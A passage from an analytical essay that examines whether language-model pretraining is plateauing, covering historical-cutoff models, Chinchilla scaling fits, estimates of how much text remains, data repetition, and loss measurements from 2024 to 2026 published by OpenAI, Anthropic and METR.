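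| Model | Text up to | Parameters | School science questions right | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | – |

The science questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The last column gives the share of historical events from before the cutoff that an instruction-tuned version of the model could both date and describe.

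The clearest test so far of whether models can go beyond old text uses programming problems. Levine and colleagues showed models with a 1930 cutoff a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that shifts them back by changing one character, a plus to a minus. The researchers take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but a model could also make a one-character change by chance in 100 attempts. The models improved slowly with size and remained far behind equivalent models trained on the web.

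Hla asked GPT-1900 about physics, which is closer to what Hassabis has in mind. One reason not to expect much is that GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on school science, as the table shows. If it fails to anticipate twentieth-century physics, the most likely explanation is that it can't do nineteenth-century physics either.

#### Why a failure shows little

These models are weak mostly because old text is scarce and badly transcribed. TypewriterLM's whole corpus is about 0.4% the size of DeepSeek's. Its dedicated collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society, has 70 million tokens, although the library books that make up most of the corpus also include science. Luo, Sun and Love's small neuroscience model was trained on almost 19 times as much text as the Royal Society collection, all from a single field.

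Nearly all of this text comes from scanned pages, which software transcribes with many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

The talkie team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better on average, but about half the gap disappeared when the team removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so old text can teach a model quite a lot. In April 2026 the team estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable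 than Einstein, and the supply of old books left to scan is limited.

#### Why a success might not be a discovery

A model's impressive answer could come from text written after its training cutoff. An early version of talkie, whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The final version still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newer text gets in because later editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and because library records often have the wrong date.

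Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a dating error. For some journals, the library's catalogue gives the year the series began, so volumes from decades later can pass the filter. This is a particular problem for a test on relativity, because most of the major physics journals of 1915 were already old.

The test found few leaks: under the stricter marking, the models could recall at most 0.1% of events after their cutoffs. But TypewriterLM recalls only 6.2% of events from before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the test detects about one leak in sixteen.

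Post-training can introduce modern ideas even when the pretraining text is free of them. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely, so its correct physics answers may draw on modern knowledge. talkie's developers used Claude to grade its replies, and Levine and colleagues report that a smaller version was "speaking in listicles" after this training. TypewriterLM's researchers allowed only replies whose words, apart from common function words, came from an old source passage. This is the safest of the three methods, but the model still trailed talkie on recall.

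The questioner can leak the answer too. General relativity grew out of Einstein's equivalence principle, the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Asking a model whether a man in a falling lift would feel his own weight gives away most of that idea. Asking whether light might come in separate packets does the same for early quantum theory, and a model that tends to agree with its questioner will seem to have discovered the theory itself. One safeguard is to ask equally leading questions about theories that turned out to be wrong. If the model endorses those as readily, its right answers are very weak evidence of ability. The experimenter should also count every attempt, since picking the best of a hundred answers uses knowledge that nobody had in 1900.

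#### Which year to choose

Some researchers doubt that any amount of old text would be enough. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Zahavy argues that language models can generalise from data, derive consequences and choose among known explanations, but can't invent a cause that no existing text describes. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) raises a similar doubt using Max Planck's work of 1900, and summarises Zahavy's main example, Einstein's equivalence principle. Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so Zahavy thinks the principle can't have come from compressing the available data. Yet Zahavy accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

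The choice of 1911 matters because Einstein had published a first version of the equivalence principle in 1907, in German, so a complete 1911 corpus would already contain the leap that Zahavy considers out of reach. Passing Hassabis's test would still be remarkable, but Zahavy could reply that the model had only worked out the consequences of that principle. A cutoff of 1906 would test the disagreement much more directly. Neither talkie nor TypewriterLM is suitable for either test, because talkie's cutoff is too late and both models were trained mainly on English text, while much of the relevant physics was in German.

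Unsolved problems avoid leakage because no text contains their answers. However, the AI systems that have recently solved some of them went through much more than pretraining.

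## How much text is left and what scaling laws predict

Premise 4 of the plateau argument is a forecast that the supply of text will run short and that each addition of text will help less than the last. Researchers have proposed formulas and dates for both parts, which makes this premise easier to test than the others.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula to the losses:

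$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text for a limited number of steps. The values of $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit.

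Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text. Until then, developers had mostly made their models larger while training each on about 300 billion tokens. Text became a much scarcer resource because the new advice called for far more of it as models grew.

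The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours off a chart in the original paper, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors that it should have added up. The original paper had also rounded its constants too much. The published fit implied that a model should get about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected fit gives about 20, which matches what Chinchilla itself had.

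With the unrounded constants, the two versions are:

$$L_{\text{published}} = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.974, of which 0.081 comes from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited training text. The table shows how the loss changes if the model stays the same size and the text keeps doubling.

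| Training tokens | Loss, published fit | Loss, corrected fit | Gain from the last doubling, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | – |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.895 | 1.957 | 0.017 |
| 5.6 trillion | 1.874 | 1.944 | 0.013 |
| 11.2 trillion | 1.857 | 1.934 | 0.010 |

Each doubling takes twice as much new text as the one before and gives 78% of the previous doubling's gain. Enlarging the model as well helps, but halving the whole gap between Chinchilla's loss and $E$ would still take about 49 times the compute and nearly seven times the text. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* adds that a year of progress in algorithms may cut the compute needed to a third, but each further improvement still takes exponentially more compute.

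The formula is more reliable for choosing the ratio of tokens to parameters than for predicting loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio barely changes with the compute budget because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts loss less accurately the further it is extrapolated to larger budgets, and any forecast for the 2030s extrapolates it a very long way.

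### Why the floor is not a ceiling on intelligence

$E$ is the entropy of the text. It doesn't measure how capable the text's best predictor would be, so it doesn't show where models would stop getting smarter. If every web page ended with a random ten-digit serial number, $E$ would rise because nobody can predict random digits, but a perfect predictor would still predict the rest of the page exactly as well as before.

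Small changes in loss can also reflect large changes in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, less than half the gain from the last doubling in the table. Predicting product descriptions slightly better could lower the loss by the same amount, so diminishing returns in loss don't show whether returns in research ability diminish at the same rate.

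The two fits also give different values for the floor, $E$, although they describe nearly the same experiments. The values differ by 0.12, which is more than either of Chinchilla's two shortfalls on the corrected fit.

### "Peak data"

Sutskever argued at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that computing power was growing faster than the supply of text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, he compared training text to fossil fuel and said that "we have but one internet". He predicted that the era of pretraining would end, but he expected further progress from AI agents, synthetic data and letting models compute for longer before they answer.

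The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from an estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, the paper gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens and a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Including private messages and closed social networks raises the figure to about 3,100 trillion, but using those would violate people's privacy, and no single developer has access to all of them.

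Developers can't use most of the 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and allowed for training on it several times. For example, keeping 20% and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give that figure as the effective stock in Epoch's summary of the revised paper, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

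The web grows by perhaps 0% to 10% a year, while training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold. At that pace, a developer using 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach 300 trillion in less than three and a half years. The revised forecast gave 2028 as the median date for developers to use up the stock, with an 80% chance that they would do so between 2026 and 2032. They would run out sooner if they trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, as many do.

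The original 2022 version of this forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. That date was pushed back after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* brought the date forward, saying that general-purpose public text could plausibly run out before 2027. Epoch AI still expected developers to have enough data overall until 2030, mainly because of synthetic data and images, audio and video. Outsiders can't easily check whether the text has run out, since developers of leading models often keep the size of their training sets secret.

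Running out of text would not stop improvement at once, because developers could still train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could match the gains from up to another hundredfold increase in ordinary, balanced scaling before levelling off. Under the corrected formula, 300 trillion tokens would leave a data shortfall of 0.011 however large the model, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. The published constants give 0.031 for 300 trillion tokens. With either set of constants, the known stock would remove most of Chinchilla's shortfall.

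People could also write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a poor way to enlarge the web, but paying a few thousand scientists to write down what they usually leave out could improve its coverage, even though it would add little text.

### Reading the same text again

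A developer can train a model on the same text several times. Each pass is called an epoch, and how far repetition stretches the supply of text depends on how quickly later epochs become less useful.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out. In one comparison, a model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, while another of the same size read 178 billion different tokens once. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

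$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times, however many passes the model makes. Mixing in Python code also helped, and could effectively double the available text even for tests of ordinary language.

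More recent measurements are less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text instead of relying on a fitted law. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, so a second pass costs almost nothing. They also found the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

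$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

This is about five passes at the usual 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. If each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass, five passes are worth three times the unique text, whereas the 2023 formula gives 4.5 times.

Further passes over the same text can make a model worse, which the 2023 formula doesn't account for. About a quarter of the runs with repeated text that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. When they kept the text fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion. With half a billion unique tokens, their fitted curves reached the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and any extra compute made the model worse.

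Premise 4 therefore holds in a limited form. A fixed body of text supports only so much useful training, and rereading the text multiplies that amount by roughly three to five. But the models tested were small and trained with one recipe, and better methods of preventing memorisation might raise the limit.

### Nesov's projection for 2031

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, has estimated how far pretraining can go before text or money runs out. In 2026 he projected that about 200 trillion unique tokens would be available for a model trained in 2031 with $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations. That is 200 times the roughly $10^{27}$ operations that the largest models of 2026 probably took. The 2031 model might have 1,000 trillion parameters and use about 40 trillion of them for any one token (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*).

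At six operations per active parameter per token, that budget is enough to train on about 830 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the unique text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over the same text work nearly as well as training on new text. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones at slightly more than four passes. The projection therefore fits both studies' measurements, although their models were thousands of times smaller and had no inactive parameters. Nesov thinks a model with so many inactive parameters would ideally have about four times as much text for its size, but expects the shortfall to do little harm to performance.

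Finding the text may be harder. Two hundred trillion tokens is 39% of Epoch's median estimate for the indexed web, which is at the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered usable. Nesov accepts that a developer who needs that much text will have to include lower-quality text. The computing power depends on data centres that draw 10 gigawatts, compared with about 300 megawatts for the models of 2026, and on investors willing to pay for them.

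Nesov also expects scaling to slow. By his rough estimate, the largest practical models grew tenfold in the year to 2026, the next tenfold increase will take two years, and the one after that will take four. After 2031, another tenfold increase in compute would be difficult. If these estimates are right, money and text will run short at about the same time, and pretraining has several more years of improvement left.

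Nesov expects the 2031 base model to be a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which he thinks will have to supply the deep new skills.

### From loss to scientific papers

A predicted loss doesn't tell anyone whether a model can do research. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to connect the two, which they later called the Direct Approach. They assume that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. The method then works out how much compute would make the papers that hard to tell apart:

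1. A judge reads a text one token at a time, starting with even odds that a human or a model wrote it, and updates the odds after every token by Bayes' rule.
2. For human text, each token provides on average $L - E$ units of evidence, because the model's excess loss is also its divergence from human writing.
3. The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are nine to one. That takes $\ln 9$, or 2.20 units, in one direction. Since the judge will be wrong a tenth of the time, the average is $0.9 \times 2.20 - 0.1 \times 2.20 = 1.76$.
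4. A human judge misses most of the evidence, so the number of tokens increases by a slowdown factor $s$.
5. The judge therefore needs about $k$ tokens, where

$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}$$

6. Setting $k$ to the length of a scientific paper gives the required loss, and the Chinchilla formula converts that into compute.

Chinchilla's excess loss on the corrected fit is 0.157. At that loss, an ideal judge would need 11 tokens to identify its writing, and a human who needs 50 times as much text would need about 560 tokens, roughly a page.

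Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff to guess the slowdown and the required length for a research paper. Their guesses ranged from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length. With the middle values, 53 and 21,000, the published Chinchilla constants give roughly $10^{35}$ operations. The sceptic in Patel's *Will scaling work?* bases the claim of a 100,000-fold shortage of text on that figure.

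The corrected constants give about $3 \times 10^{32}$ operations, a few hundred times less. The text required is then about 75 times Epoch's effective stock, which is still a large shortage but a much smaller one. The slowdown factor matters even more. A factor of 289 gives $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations and about 220 trillion tokens, which the web could supply, while a factor of 10 gives about $4 \times 10^{36}$ operations. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the factor by having volunteers read text word by word until they were 90% sure who wrote it. Until someone measures it well, the method can't show whether there is enough text.

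The sceptic also treated the result as the amount of compute a model needs, when it was meant as an upper limit. A reader's comment on Patel's essay called this reading almost the opposite of the truth. A model might do research competently in a style nobody would mistake for a human's, just as a Go program can play well and still be easy to recognise. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it depends on the scaling law continuing to hold. A shortage of text for perfect imitation is therefore weak evidence for a plateau.

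#### Does imitating a paper take the ability to do the research?

The upper limit holds only if the assumption about competence is right. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a LessWrong post about the method, objected that important new papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that matches the existing literature might only be good at restating it. The commenter also doubted that loss on random web text is very informative about loss on scientific papers.

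The first objection is too strong when applied to ordinary research. Most papers make modest advances, so a model that could write typical new papers with results that held up would be doing useful science. But it would match typical authors, including those whose findings fail to replicate.

A more serious difficulty comes from the slowdown factor. An ideal judge, who knows the true distribution of human papers, would notice if a model's reported measurements were wrong more often than scientists' measurements are. To satisfy that judge, a model would need a great deal of information about how experiments turn out. A human judge is much easier to satisfy. With a slowdown of 53, a model passes if its paper contains no more than $1.76 \times 53$, or about 93, units of evidence against it. Guessing among ten equally plausible results, only one of which is right, adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3 units.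 If the rest of the writing were perfect, a paper could include guessed results for 40 experiments and still pass.

The factor that lowers the forecast to a feasible level also weakens the guarantee of competence. How much this matters depends on whether a reader can check the work just by reading it. An expert can check a mathematical proof this way, so a model that consistently satisfied such an expert would have to be able to prove things. But if a paper reports the Q of a sapphire crystal, a reader can only check that the number is plausible and the method sounds right. To find out whether the number is true, someone has to suspend the crystal and measure it.

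## Whether pretraining has plateaued: measurements from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 it became common to say that pretraining had run its course. Two years later, OpenAI published measurements in which its base models were improving faster than at any time since 2022. These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people use "plateau" for several different things. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, separates three of them:

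- Scaling laws: whether loss still falls by the predicted amount when a developer adds parameters, text and compute.
- Growth of training runs: how much more compute the leading developers use each year.
- Value of scaling: how much more useful a model becomes with each tenfold increase in compute.

Almost three years after GPT-4 came out, Ord thought the scaling laws might well still hold without any change in the trend. But the yearly growth in pretraining compute had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and each tenfold increase helped less than before. One possible reason is that developers had already trained on all the books and had little left to add except things like Reddit comments. Ord estimated that pretraining was contributing about half as much to AI progress as it had before GPT-4, and he left open whether the slowdown would be permanent. His estimate covers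 only the effect of adding more chips. He separately counts reductions in loss from methods that learn more from the same compute.

Premise 4 of the plateau argument requires that either the scaling law stops holding or scaling stops being valuable. If developers stop enlarging their training runs for a while, perhaps because chips are scarce, that is weak evidence about what models can learn from text.

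### A disappointing model and a smaller one

The case for a plateau rests largely on two OpenAI models. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out that February. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Ord, GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI soon withdrew it.

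GPT-5 came out that summer. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it instead used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. xAI seems to have scaled up compute further than anyone else, but its Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. All these compute figures are outside estimates, and those for xAI's largest run differ by a factor of ten.

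A shortage of chips explains much of this. According to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The chips in common use by 2025 were about three times as powerful, so a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed more than 800,000 of them for the same time. Epoch AI's analyst estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would probably have tied up half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and test new ideas. Meanwhile, training models to reason offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

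GPT-5 shows that OpenAI stopped enlarging its runs, for good reasons unrelated to a shortage of text. GPT-4.5 is better evidence for a plateau, because OpenAI paid for a larger run and then decided the result wasn't worth keeping in service. Grok 4 also suggests a plateau, although some people suspect that xAI's training methods were behind its rivals'.

AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published an assessment in November 2026. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the biggest advances since 2021, but thinks that developers are running out of fresh, good data and that training the leading models has become too expensive. It expects progress to come instead from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer.

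This judgement is about supply and cost, so it can be correct even if the scaling law still holds. It is also compatible with the finding of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, that AI capability was accelerating and not plateauing. The Index covers finished models, which can improve through post-training even when their base models do not. The AI100 panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and OpenAI published its loss figures twelve days later.

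### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos Preview

The first prominent counterexample was Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and better post-training, and said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. Google published no loss values or compute figures, so outsiders could not check his claims, which he made while announcing the product.

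Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored about 161. At the earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

The estimated acceleration depends on which model is taken as the start of the new trend. The rate rose to 28.8 points a year if the trend begins with Opus 4.5, and to 67.4 if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. Dropping one data point more than doubles the estimate, so it is of little use as a forecast.

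It is also unclear how much of the jump came from pretraining. Anthropic attributed it to human research and kept the details private. Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that training Mythos took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and he expected that larger or better pretraining explained a substantial part of the jump. If his estimate of the operations is right, a run of that size arrived about a year earlier than Epoch AI's analyst had predicted. According to leaked information, Mythos also belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, returned to the old trend, as one would expect if model size explained much of the jump.

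But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, suggests another explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

Capability scores can't show whether pretraining has plateaued, because several things changed at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that the 2024 acceleration coincided with more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and models that write out their reasoning. Three of its four measures showed acceleration. The fourth, from a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, did not. Isolating pretraining's contribution requires a measurement taken before post-training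 starts.

### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use the measure for shared safety standards. In his view, most AI techniques are ways of "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text.

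The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. OpenAI had already relied on such a test for GPT-4.5. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that web corpora often contain public benchmark questions, so a model can score well by remembering them. OpenAI keeps its test code out of the training data.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. To turn them into probabilities, one has to know which logarithm OpenAI used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the chart's measure as the average negative natural logarithm, so a loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ for the correct token. With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's value would have meant 50% instead of 37%.

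| Point in the series | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 |
| First groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 2.0 |

These are geometric averages, so a few badly predicted tokens lower them sharply. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and the next 10%, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric average is 30%.

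The increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds over a sequence. For a function of 100 tokens, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model's probability for the whole function about three million times higher ($e^{15}$).

Pachocki also thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. The expectation about a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is harder to evaluate because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even if we could forecast the loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know what a model at 0.69 could do.

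#### What happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

Zvi Mowshowitz compares the models in the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss starts to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and it is far lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2.

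People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were therefore right, at least about the models it was selling. But GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a much later model. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4 at predicting text, but the improvement wasn't worth enough to customers, or to OpenAI, to justify the cost. By Ord's distinction, GPT-4.5 is evidence against the value of scaling, but not against the scaling law.

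The chart can't test the law because it plots loss against date, while the law relates loss to compute. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI used roughly the same compute for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the Chinchilla formula would predict roughly the same loss for both.

### METR's analysis of the acceleration

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and the best fit put the breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one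 fits the earlier trend.

At the faster rate, 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months. At the slower rate, this would take roughly three to four years. However, the faster rate is based on less than a year of releases, and it can't continue for long. It would bring the loss to zero in under five years, but no model can predict code perfectly, since programmers make arbitrary choices.

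#### A backlog of improvements

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers perhaps the least surprising explanation, which gw thinks METR should have included. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In March 2026 it had a new model, codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its last successful run had needed, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2, which is long enough for a very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months.

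If gw is right, the flat and steep stretches should be considered together, and the long-run rate lies somewhere between them. Part of the acceleration would then be a one-off, as OpenAI used up improvements it had accumulated. The acceleration would still be evidence against the view that the flat stretch showed the text had run out.

#### Problems with the measurement

Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

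A change of tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, may also distort the comparison, because OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than two years of improvement at the early trend's rate, so the flat stretch could hide some real progress if OpenAI didn't correct for it. The tokenizer can't easily explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

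#### Why capability scores show no matching break

When loss suddenly fell, the scores of finished models showed no matching break on either the ECI or METR's capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December on this mismatch. METR had reason to expect a break, since it thinks base-model loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

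The note's hypothesis is that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indexes let models write as much as is useful, so a model can score higher without a better base model.

Suppose an index rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, with the loss nearly flat, almost all 15 points would have come from better use of output tokens. If the falling loss contributed 10 points in 2026 and better use of tokens only 5, the total would still be 15 and the index would show no break. That balance would be quite a coincidence, though less of one if OpenAI moved chips and researchers from one kind of work to the other. METR presents the note as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports.

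If loss determined ability, a sevenfold acceleration should appear as an obvious break. Whatever the explanation, the missing break is a problem for treating loss as the main measure of progress.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR warns against comparing the two companies' values directly because they used different test data.

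Comparing the shapes is still useful. Both companies draw on the same web, so a shortage of text would have affected both, but Anthropic's loss kept improving for years while OpenAI's barely moved. OpenAI's stall therefore looks like a problem at OpenAI, which fits gw's account.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to relying on it as a limit because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while hardly changing the loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Lorica, Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

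### How much of the progress comes with lower loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. The study used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model in a way that doesn't depend on its tokenizer, then fitted a formula of this form:

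$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,L + c\,t$$

Here $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the release date of the finished model, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The constant $c$, the yearly improvement among models with equal loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so $c$ is 52% of their yearly improvement (interval 35% to 75%).

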